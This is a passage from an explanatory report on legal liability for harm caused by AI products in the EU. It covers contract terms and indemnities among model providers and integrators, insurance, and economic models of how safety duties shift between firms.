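The Product Liability Directive applies to manufacturers and certain firms that sell their products. It doesn't make an employer or hospital liable merely for using someone else's AI badly, and it doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help claimants in such cases. They would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

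Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with a manufacturer that has to pay for the damage when its phone charger explodes. She also wanted a law covering AI development and testing.

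Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which had yet to take effect. She also argued that Europe couldn't shape global rules while its developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said it had supported the proposal but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already dealt with some aspects of liability.

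The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Voss, a German member from Kokalari's political group, and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, had earlier asked the Commission to update and revive the proposal. A study described on the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page recommended a broader law on liability for software, partly to avoid different rules in each country.

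Van Sparrentak's charger example is weaker than it sounds, because the Product Liability Directive will treat injuries from AI systems much like injuries from chargers. Kokalari's reliance on the AI Act is also unconvincing here, because fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Benifei told Tech Policy Press in an interview that Soares cites. He added that the withdrawal left people with the old difficulties of proving fault and causation. The concern about costs is more serious for small integrators, which might face new claims over models they can't inspect.

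The gap is clearest during testing. Several members of the European Parliament, including van Sparrentak, Benifei and Voss, have argued that recent incidents exposed gaps in the protection of people and European businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, described their argument in an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Only people can claim under the Product Liability Directive, so it wouldn't help a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. It might not help a person either if the developer was still testing the agent, since the Directive covers products only once they are on the EU market or in commercial use there. Where the Directive doesn't apply, both would have to rely on national laws about fault.

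When the Commission withdrew its proposal, it said it would assess whether a new one was warranted. In November 2026 Garcia spoke about her son at a seminar in the European Parliament organised by the liberal group Renew Europe. The group's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) says the Commission's assessment should consider how easily a family can get redress when a child is harmed.

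## How firms shift losses among themselves

Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive bars a company from using a contract to limit an injured person's claim, but it doesn't prevent a toymaker and a model developer from agreeing which of them will bear the loss after the injured person is paid. Firms make these agreements in licences and terms of service, which an integrator may accept by clicking a button.

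Contracts matter even more for losses outside the Directive, such as purely financial ones. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses.

### Disclaimers in open-source licences

Under the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers both Apollo and Autoware, contributors give no warranty and accept no liability to users unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. A carmaker that recalls 50,000 cars over a flaw in Autoware must therefore bear the cost itself, unless it bought its version from a company that offers its own warranty. The licence requires such a company to reimburse the original contributors if its warranty leads to claims against them.

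The MIT licence for openpilot contains a similar disclaimer, but it binds only people who accept the licence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software*, the lawyer Overly explained that anyone else hurt by a malfunction could still sue for negligence. For full protection, comma.ai's founder would need users to promise to use the software only for research, not to harm anyone, and to pay any damages if someone sued the developer.

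The introductory file for *openpilot* includes a promise of this last kind, called an indemnity. Every user "shall indemnify and hold harmless" comma.ai and its shareholders, subcontractors and customers against claims resulting from that user's use of the software. The indemnity covers legal fees as well as damages.

This indemnity is probably worth little. Many drivers who install openpilot will never open the file, and EU law doesn't hold consumers to unfair standard terms. Even if a court enforced the promise, few drivers could pay for somebody's lifelong medical care. The same words in a contract with a large bus operator would be worth much more.

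### What model providers promise their customers

Anthropic supplies its models "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which make the customer responsible for checking whether the output suits the customer's purpose. The terms cap either side's liability to the other at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A firm whose product stopped working during the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 could have claimed little under these terms.

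The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Anthropic promises to defend a paying customer, and to pay any damages a court awards, if someone claims that the service or its output "violates any third-party intellectual property right". In return, the customer indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to data the customer supplies or to uses that break Anthropic's usage policy. Neither side has to pay to the extent that a claim arises from the other's violation of the law.

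OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, and OpenAI also indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims. The customer's indemnity is broader, covering any third party's claim against OpenAI related to "Customer Applications", the products the customer builds with OpenAI's models. The clause makes no exception for physical injury or for a fault in the model. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows that OpenAI's January 2026 business terms still leave indemnities outside the cap.

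OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend its indemnity to copyright and similar claims about a model's output. Customers lose this protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, or if the claim concerns output they altered or combined with other firms' products. The indemnity does not cover test versions. The terms also make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

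Google Cloud offers protection against claims "like copyright infringement" over either its training data or its models' output. Its covered services include a navigation assistant for cars. A carmaker would have protection if the assistant's words infringed a copyright, but apparently not if they distracted a driver and caused a crash. None of the three companies' standard indemnities covers physical or psychological injury.

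A reasonable explanation for this is that a provider chose its training data and can estimate the copyright risk across all its customers, whereas the risk of injury depends on whether a customer is making a toy or a spreadsheet. But that doesn't justify making the customer pay for injuries caused by faults in the model, as OpenAI's clause seems to do.

### What surveys of contracts found

Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared AI suppliers' contracts with those for other online software. The data came from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts and holds thousands of technology agreements. Mack doesn't say how many of them were AI contracts, so the percentages may come from a small sample:

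| Term | AI contracts | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises that the supplier will comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33% of the AI contracts indemnified the customer against intellectual property claims. Caps on the supplier's liability are normal throughout the software industry, and AI suppliers differ from other software suppliers more in how little they promise about the product. OpenAI promises in its agreement that its services will match their documentation, but that wouldn't help a toymaker if the documentation didn't mention children.

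*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents governing nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently made users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. Some, including those for Cursor and Replit, also required users to indemnify the supplier. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid. Treude points out that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it.

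Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) found in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that all six generative AI services they studied disclaimed any assurance of quality to consumers, including paying ones. Newman and Sawicki (2026) describe *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* as the first large-scale empirical study of such terms. Some of their findings were surprisingly favourable to users, but they warn that terms few people read can eliminate whole categories of legal claim.

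Negotiated contracts may not deal with AI specifically either. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely mentioned AI's particular risks.

### Recovering money from the other firm

Recourse is the paying firm's claim against another liable firm. Article 14 of the Directive, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, provides for recourse but leaves the details to national law. A court might divide the loss according to how much each firm contributed to the defect.

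Article 12(2) lets an integrator waive this right by contract against a small software supplier. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. Its partner and linked companies count toward these limits, so a large company usually can't qualify by creating a tiny subsidiary.

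A start-up can therefore sell a speech filter to a large toymaker without risking bankruptcy over one accident, as long as the toymaker can pay the injured family. The waiver doesn't bind the family, which can still sue the start-up.

The Directive doesn't specify whether a large provider can limit recourse by contract. An integrator could argue that the exception for small firms would be pointless if every supplier could obtain a waiver. The provider could reply that Article 14 leaves the matter to national contract law, and that a cap is less drastic than a waiver. Anthropic's cap expressly extends to strict product liability, as far as the law permits. Its contracts with European customers fall under Irish law and require arbitration in Dublin, so a public court may not settle the question soon.

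### A €500,000 fire

Suppose the talking bear from the previous section causes a worse fire that costs the family €500,000. The toymaker had paid the developer of its hosted model €40,000 in fees over the previous 12 months. A court finds both firms liable and the developer 60% responsible, because its safeguards failed in long conversations.

If the contract doesn't mention recourse and the toymaker pays the family €500,000, the toymaker can recover €300,000 from the developer. A valid cap at 12 months' fees reduces that to €40,000, and the toymaker bears the other €460,000.

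The family might collect from the developer instead. If the toymaker has promised to indemnify the developer against every claim related to its product, the developer can demand the whole €500,000 from the toymaker, plus its legal costs. The toymaker then bears the full loss for an accident that was mostly the developer's fault.

The toymaker's insolvency changes the result. The family collects €500,000 from the developer, because the cap can't limit the family's claim. The developer can still claim its indemnity from the toymaker, but only alongside the other creditors. If creditors receive 5 cents for each euro owed, the developer recovers €25,000 and bears €475,000.

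| Situation | Who pays the family | Toymaker's final loss | Developer's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terms on recourse | Toymaker | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Valid cap of €40,000 | Toymaker | €460,000 | €40,000 |
| Broad indemnity from a solvent toymaker | Developer | €500,000 | €0 |
| Same indemnity, toymaker insolvent | Developer | €25,000, paid from its remaining assets | €475,000 |
| Small developer, recourse waived | Toymaker | €500,000 | €0 |

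The table leaves out legal costs and assumes that each term is enforceable, which may not be true in some countries. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses.

A developer that requires thousands of small firms to indemnify it broadly is better protected against minor accidents than serious ones, because the larger the damages, the less likely a small firm is to be able to pay them.

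### Carmakers that promise to pay

Some carmakers have publicly offered to cover losses that might otherwise fall on their customers. IEEE Spectrum reported that Tesla and Volvo had said they would take responsibility for faults in their self-driving software. These general statements don't settle important cases, such as when a driver-assistance system makes a mistake while the driver isn't watching the road. Tesla contested its liability for a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, and in 2025 a jury held it one-third responsible.

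Mercedes-Benz limited its promise to one system, Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. In California and Nevada it worked only on approved freeways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather, behind another vehicle. The driver had to take over within ten seconds of an alert from the car. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility if a fault in the system caused a crash under these conditions, but not if the driver had ignored an alert.

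Philip Koopman, an American vehicle safety researcher, objected that Mercedes was only promising to take responsibility for product defects, which the law already required. The promise may still spare a customer an argument about who was driving. According to German press reports in January 2026, however, Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, so the promise now has less practical reach.

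The Chinese carmaker BYD made a simpler offer in July 2025, saying it would cover losses from accidents during automated parking in cars in China with its "God's Eye" assistance system. Owners could claim through BYD's after-sales service instead of their own insurer, so their premiums wouldn't rise. Parking accidents happen at walking pace and usually damage little more than bodywork, so covering them costs much less than covering accidents on motorways.

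The company whose name is on the car makes these promises. If it bought the software from a supplier, whether it can recover the money depends on their contract.

### Insurance

To get injured people paid quickly, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a car's insurer pay when the car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker. It can refuse to compensate the policyholder for injuries caused by software changes the policy prohibited, or by a failure to install an update the policyholder knew was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but may recover the money from the policyholder.

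Firms that build on AI models usually rely on ordinary business insurance, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. A toymaker whose policy has this exclusion would have no cover for the bear's fire. For a different kind of policy, which covers directors and professional mistakes, the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI.

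In *AI Insurance Gap*, the law firm Honigman asks what a supplier's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance behind it. The same question applies to an integrator's promise to indemnify a model developer. If the toymaker's policy excludes AI and the claim bankrupts the company, the developer may bear the loss. A careful developer would ask to see the policy before relying on the indemnity.

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay if performance later falls well below the tested level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, asks firms that sell AI agents to pass an audit against its own standard, which includes tests for false answers, data leaks and hostile prompts.

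A hosted model may change after the insurer has tested it, so the insurer might reasonably ask the integrator to record each version and repeat the tests.

If an insurer pays the family, it normally takes over the toymaker's right of recourse. If the contract validly caps liability at €40,000, the insurer can recover no more than that from the developer, so it should read the provider's terms before setting a premium.

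### Do contracts put losses in the right place?

Economists have a good argument for letting firms divide losses as they like. The firms can give each risk to whichever of them can prevent or insure it most cheaply, and adjust the price to match. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, and one makes toys with a 1% yearly chance of causing a €5 million loss. The expected cost is €50,000 a year. If the provider bore that cost and raised everyone's price equally, the toymaker would pay only €50 more a year, the same as firms that only write captions. If the contract leaves the risk with the toymaker, the price of its toys has to cover the €50,000.

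Customers can sometimes buy better terms, as this argument implies. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that more expensive business plans may come with higher liability caps.

But bargaining power affects the terms too. *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (Legal Evolution, 2022) reports that, in data on software contracts, 97% of suppliers' standard forms limited the supplier's liability, compared with 47% of customers' forms. Negotiation usually achieved, at most, a separate, higher cap for particular claims, such as those over data. Such caps appeared in over 32% of negotiated agreements but just over 6% of suppliers' forms. A small integrator that clicks "accept" gets the supplier's form. Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice. Its terms state that neither side counts as the drafter, so a customer would lose the benefit of the usual rule that courts read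 unclear terms against whoever wrote them.

The caps also vary less than the risks do. Common Paper, a company that offers standard contracts, found in 2026 that 96% of online software agreements set the general cap at one times the fees. If firms were matching caps to risks, the contracts for a toy and a caption writer would probably use different multiples. Legal Evolution offers a more practical explanation, advising both sides that arguing over the usual cap is seldom worthwhile.

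The integrator also needs information to price the risk it accepts. In the example, only the developer might have known that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. The toymaker would then have accepted a risk it couldn't estimate and priced the bear too low.

The efficiency argument is therefore most convincing when a carmaker and a large software supplier negotiate with access to test results. It is weak when a small firm accepts a model provider's standard terms, especially if that firm couldn't pay for a serious accident.

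## Whether a duty on one firm makes the product safer

Unlike contracts, which divide losses after an accident, safety laws are meant to prevent accidents by requiring someone to take more care. Lawmakers who want safer AI toys could put that duty on the toymaker, the model's developer or both. Requiring more of one firm can make the toy more dangerous than before, even if that firm is the one best able to do the job, because the other firm may then do less.

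### The cheapest firm to prevent an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent. The rule works well when one firm can clearly prevent the harm more cheaply than the others. Google, for example, can fix a flaw in Android's shared code once, whereas dozens of phone makers would each have to write the same fix.

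The rule is less useful when two firms should both act. Suppose a talking bear causes an average of €100,000 of harm a year. The developer of its model could test long conversations for €15,000, and the toymaker could test the bear with children for €25,000. Either precaution alone would reduce the harm to €60,000, and both would reduce it to €20,000.

| Who runs tests | Harm | Cost of tests | Total |
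|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Developer only | €60,000 | €15,000 | €75,000 |
| Toymaker only | €60,000 | €25,000 | €85,000 |
| Both | €20,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |

The developer can prevent harm more cheaply than the toymaker can. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm and the toymaker for none, only the developer will test, and the total cost will be €15,000 higher than it could be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, explains that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it will invest too little in preventing it.

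Splitting the loss equally doesn't solve this. The toymaker's tests would prevent €40,000 of harm but save the toymaker only €20,000, which is less than the tests cost. If a court could see what each firm had done, it could make whichever firm skipped its tests pay for the loss, and both would run them. But neither firm can see how the other did its testing, and a court may not be able to find out either. Hopkins and colleagues add that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would help people identify and isolate a failure.

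### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release. Sites that distribute models would be responsible for showing where files came from and keeping them intact. Product builders would be responsible for what the system can access and do, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where governments set separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

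Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a similar approach for courts. A court would trace the human decisions behind an AI system, from the goal its developers trained it to pursue to how a company supervised it after release. It would then grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert acknowledges that it is unclear how much each party owes when many build one system, and that fault inside an opaque model is hard to prove.

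Both proposals improve on choosing a single best firm, because they can give duties to several firms at once. They help less in deciding how strict each duty should be. FoloToy controlled what its bear was for and OpenAI controlled the model's safeguards, but the right amount of testing for each depended on how much the other had done. A new duty on one could also have changed how much testing the other chose to do.

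### A model of two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study that reaction in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their model measures safety on a single scale. A provider first raises safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². An integrator sees the result and raises safety to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Because each firm's cost grows with the square of its improvement, each further increase in safety costs that firm more than the last.

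Safer products bring in more money, so revenue is rb₁. The provider receives a share δ of it and the integrator receives the rest:

Provider's profit = δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

Integrator's profit = (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. The integrator moves last, so we solve for its choice first. If it adds x to the provider's safety level, it gains x/2 in revenue and pays x². Its profit is highest when x = 0.25, whatever the provider has done. The provider knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it also contributes 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5/2 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

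### How a weak rule reduces safety

Now suppose a law requires the integrator's finished product to reach at least 0.49. Although the product already reaches 0.5, the law would let the provider contribute nothing and leave the integrator to make up the difference.

The integrator would prefer to add only 0.25, but it could not legally sell the result, so it must add 0.49 or give up the product. Adding 0.49 earns it 0.49/2 − 0.49² = 0.0049, which is just above zero, so it stays. The provider spends nothing and receives 0.245, compared with 0.1875 before the law. Safety has fallen to 0.49, and the integrator has lost almost all its profit.

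An even weaker rule can reduce safety more. A provider that contributes nothing earns half of the legal minimum, so it gains by not contributing once the minimum exceeds 0.375. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by 24%, while a minimum of 0.37 would change nothing. The harmful range is narrower when the integrator receives most of the revenue. If the provider received only a tenth, the range would start at 0.475.

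Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer calling the provider's behaviour free-riding. The headline is broader than the result, because in the model a weak rule for the provider alone doesn't reduce safety.

### Rules for both firms

Suppose the law instead requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each firm then contributes 0.5, pays 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue, for a profit of 0.25. Safety has doubled, and both firms earn more than they did without any rules. These levels also give them the highest possible combined profit. Without the law, each firm does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the extra revenue.

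The firms can't reach this result by promising to contribute more. Suppose they agree on the same levels and the provider contributes 0.5. If the integrator keeps its promise, it earns 0.25. If it contributes only its usual 0.25, safety is 0.75 and the integrator earns 0.75/2 − 0.25² = 0.3125. It would therefore break its promise, leaving the provider with 0.75/2 − 0.5² = 0.125. The provider expects this and contributes only 0.25 from the start.

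This happens even though the integrator can see exactly what the provider has done. A law solves the problem by making the promises enforceable. A contract with penalties might also work if a court could measure safety, but Laufer and colleagues leave more elaborate contracts to later research.

Their formulas give these results for different rules, with equal costs and equal shares:

| Minimum for the provider | Minimum for the finished product | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
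|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.1025 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A token duty on the provider doesn't prevent the problem, as the third row shows. A strict rule for the integrator alone can raise safety to 1. But the provider does only enough to keep the integrator in business and takes all the profit, so any unexpected cost would make the integrator give up.

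In the model, Calabresi's rule is good enough when safety work costs the integrator much more than the provider. If it costs ten times as much, the best level for the two firms together is 0.55, and a minimum of 0.5 for the provider alone achieves 0.525, so lawmakers would lose little by ignoring the integrator. If the costs are equal, the same rule achieves 0.75 out of a possible 1.

Placing a duty on the wrong firm can make the product less safe. If the integrator's work is ten times as expensive as the provider's, safety without any rules is 0.275. A minimum of 0.17 for the integrator alone would reduce safety to 0.17, because the provider would cut its own contribution from 0.25 to about 0.08.

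### What the theorem covers

Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. With squared costs and a single scale of safety, there is always some weak rule for the integrator that reduces safety, provided that both firms receive part of the revenue. A rule is weak if it sets a minimum below the level the firms would have reached without it. A minimum at or above that level can't reduce the safety of any product on sale, because firms in the model obey the law.

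The paper also considers products with a second quality, performance. A later version proves that, with squared costs, backfiring still occurs whenever the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The researchers also let the firms negotiate their shares after learning about the rule, and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods they tried.

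With the minimum of 0.49, for example, firms that wanted the highest combined profit would give the provider 87.75% of the revenue. The provider would contribute 0.245 and the integrator would add another 0.245. The provider would no longer be idle, but safety would still be only 0.49, and the integrator would earn nothing.

Laufer and colleagues measure safety on a single scale, a large simplification that makes a provider's work and an integrator's work interchangeable. A toymaker that adds a filter for questions about matches can't prevent someone from stealing the AI model's weights. They also assume that the integrator can only add to safety, though they acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce it, citing research by Xiangyu Qi and others. If fine-tuning does reduce safety, a strict duty on the provider would achieve less than their model predicts.

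Real integrators also can't see the provider's contribution as clearly as the model assumes. Suppose the integrator believes the provider has contributed its usual 0.25, adds its own usual 0.25, and expects to clear the legal minimum of 0.49. If the provider has contributed nothing, the product's safety level is 0.25, half of what it was without the law. A provider could profit from this if customers couldn't tell the difference either.

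The model also leaves out liability. A provider that expected to compensate an injured child would have a reason to invest in safety even if the law placed no other duty on it.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model "is not a measure of any existing law" and doesn't show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. It therefore can't predict how the EU's AI Act will work, although the Act puts duties on both AI model providers and integrators. California's law on companion chatbots looks closer to the dangerous case, since it regulates the operator and not the AI model's supplier. But to tell whether that law is weak in the model's sense, a researcher would need to know how safe the chatbots would have been without it.

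### Competition between integrators

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about regulation. In its model, one provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An unsafe answer, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider and the agencies can all reduce this risk by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data improve every agency's chatbot, while an agency's data improve only its own.

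Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. But the provider may invest too little, because it pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees and receives only part of the benefit. If €100,000 of training saved the agencies €150,000 and the provider could capture half of that, the provider would lose €25,000.

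In this model, minimum safety rules raise investment whether they apply to the provider or the agencies. Tsoy says the rules do not backfire because the model includes competition and bargaining, and uses a different cost formula based on how AI models improve with more data. Very strict rules, however, can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

The timing of the negotiations probably also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the firms agree on their shares before anyone invests, so a provider that does less still receives its agreed percentage. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates afterwards, when a less safe model is worth less to its customers. If so, free-riding is a greater danger where customers can't judge a model's safety before agreeing to a price. A large bank might be able to test several models and bargain over the difference, but a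 small toymaker that accepts a published price probably can't.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy first assumes that only the agencies pay for accidents. In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable and finds a similar outcome, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. The result holds only if the agencies can afford the higher fees.

### Shared testing and open models

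Integrators can free-ride on one another as well as on the provider. If one hospital supplier discovers that a model misreads certain accents, every other firm using that model could benefit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms therefore check too little, because each pays the full cost of its own checks but gets only a small part of the benefit. Firms check even less when they have to pay for a smaller share of the harm.

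A duty to share information about flaws, like the one that manufacturers will have under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would let more firms benefit from each discovery. But it wouldn't by itself give a firm a reason to look for flaws, and it might even discourage a firm from looking if it could wait for others to report what they found.

Openness can create another problem of this kind. Fasheng Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier version of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model to firms that compete and enter the market over time. They found that a developer that publishes more about its AI model helps integrators adapt it but may also help a future rival, which gives the developer less reason to invest. This result is about investment in AI models generally, so it doesn't show that open models are less safe.

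### What joint liability could add

Joint liability gives a developer a reason to care about its customers' precautions, because it may have to pay their share of the compensation. In the bear example, suppose the developer runs its own tests but the toymaker is too poor to pay compensation. The developer would have to cover the remaining €60,000 of harm. Making the toymaker run the €25,000 tests would reduce that by €40,000, so the developer would gain even if it paid for them itself.

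The developer would still need to check that the toymaker had run them properly. That is feasible for a few large customers but difficult for thousands of small ones. A developer might refuse to supply toymakers at all, which would prevent some accidents but also keep safe toys off the market.

In an experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted some blame from an AI system to the person using it. If each defendant pays only its own share and the user has no money, an injured person can lose the user's share of the compensation. The paper therefore proposes joint liability for negligent users and deployers of generative AI. It cites Nevada, which normally makes each negligent defendant pay only its own share but keeps joint liability for spills of toxic substances.

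The experiment suggests that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent deployer careless just to make sure that somebody can pay. This is useful evidence against the common objection that jurors would blame a wealthy company for that reason, but the experiment doesn't measure whether companies would spend more on safety. The paper argues that they would, and that this would justify slower deployment.

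Joint liability also helps when nobody can prove how much of the harm each firm caused. Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up contaminated land, as a precedent. Under that law, one polluter may have to pay for a whole site even if others contributed. The polluter can then try to recover money from the others, so the companies, rather than the public, have to work out how to divide the loss.

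### Looking for evidence outside the models

Laufer illustrates free-riding with a thought experiment in which restaurants must inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. The suppliers might then relax their own checks.

Experience in the car industry suggests that a strong customer can keep a supplier from relaxing its safety work. Vehicle law puts the main duty on the carmaker, but carmakers have passed much of the work back to their suppliers by contract, usually by requiring compliance with ISO 26262. This shows that an integrator can respond to regulation by demanding more from its supplier. Laufer and colleagues' integrator can do so only by threatening to leave the market. The car industry's experience doesn't show whether suppliers would have done even more under a legal duty of their own.

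Phones might provide a more direct test. The EU's four-month deadline for security updates has applied to phone makers since June 2025, but not to Google or the chip makers. Researchers could compare how quickly those suppliers finished their fixes before and after the rules began. Google's record would be hard to interpret because the company moved most fixes to quarterly bulletins in July 2025, for phones everywhere. Data from chip makers that publish when they finish fixes would be easier to interpret.
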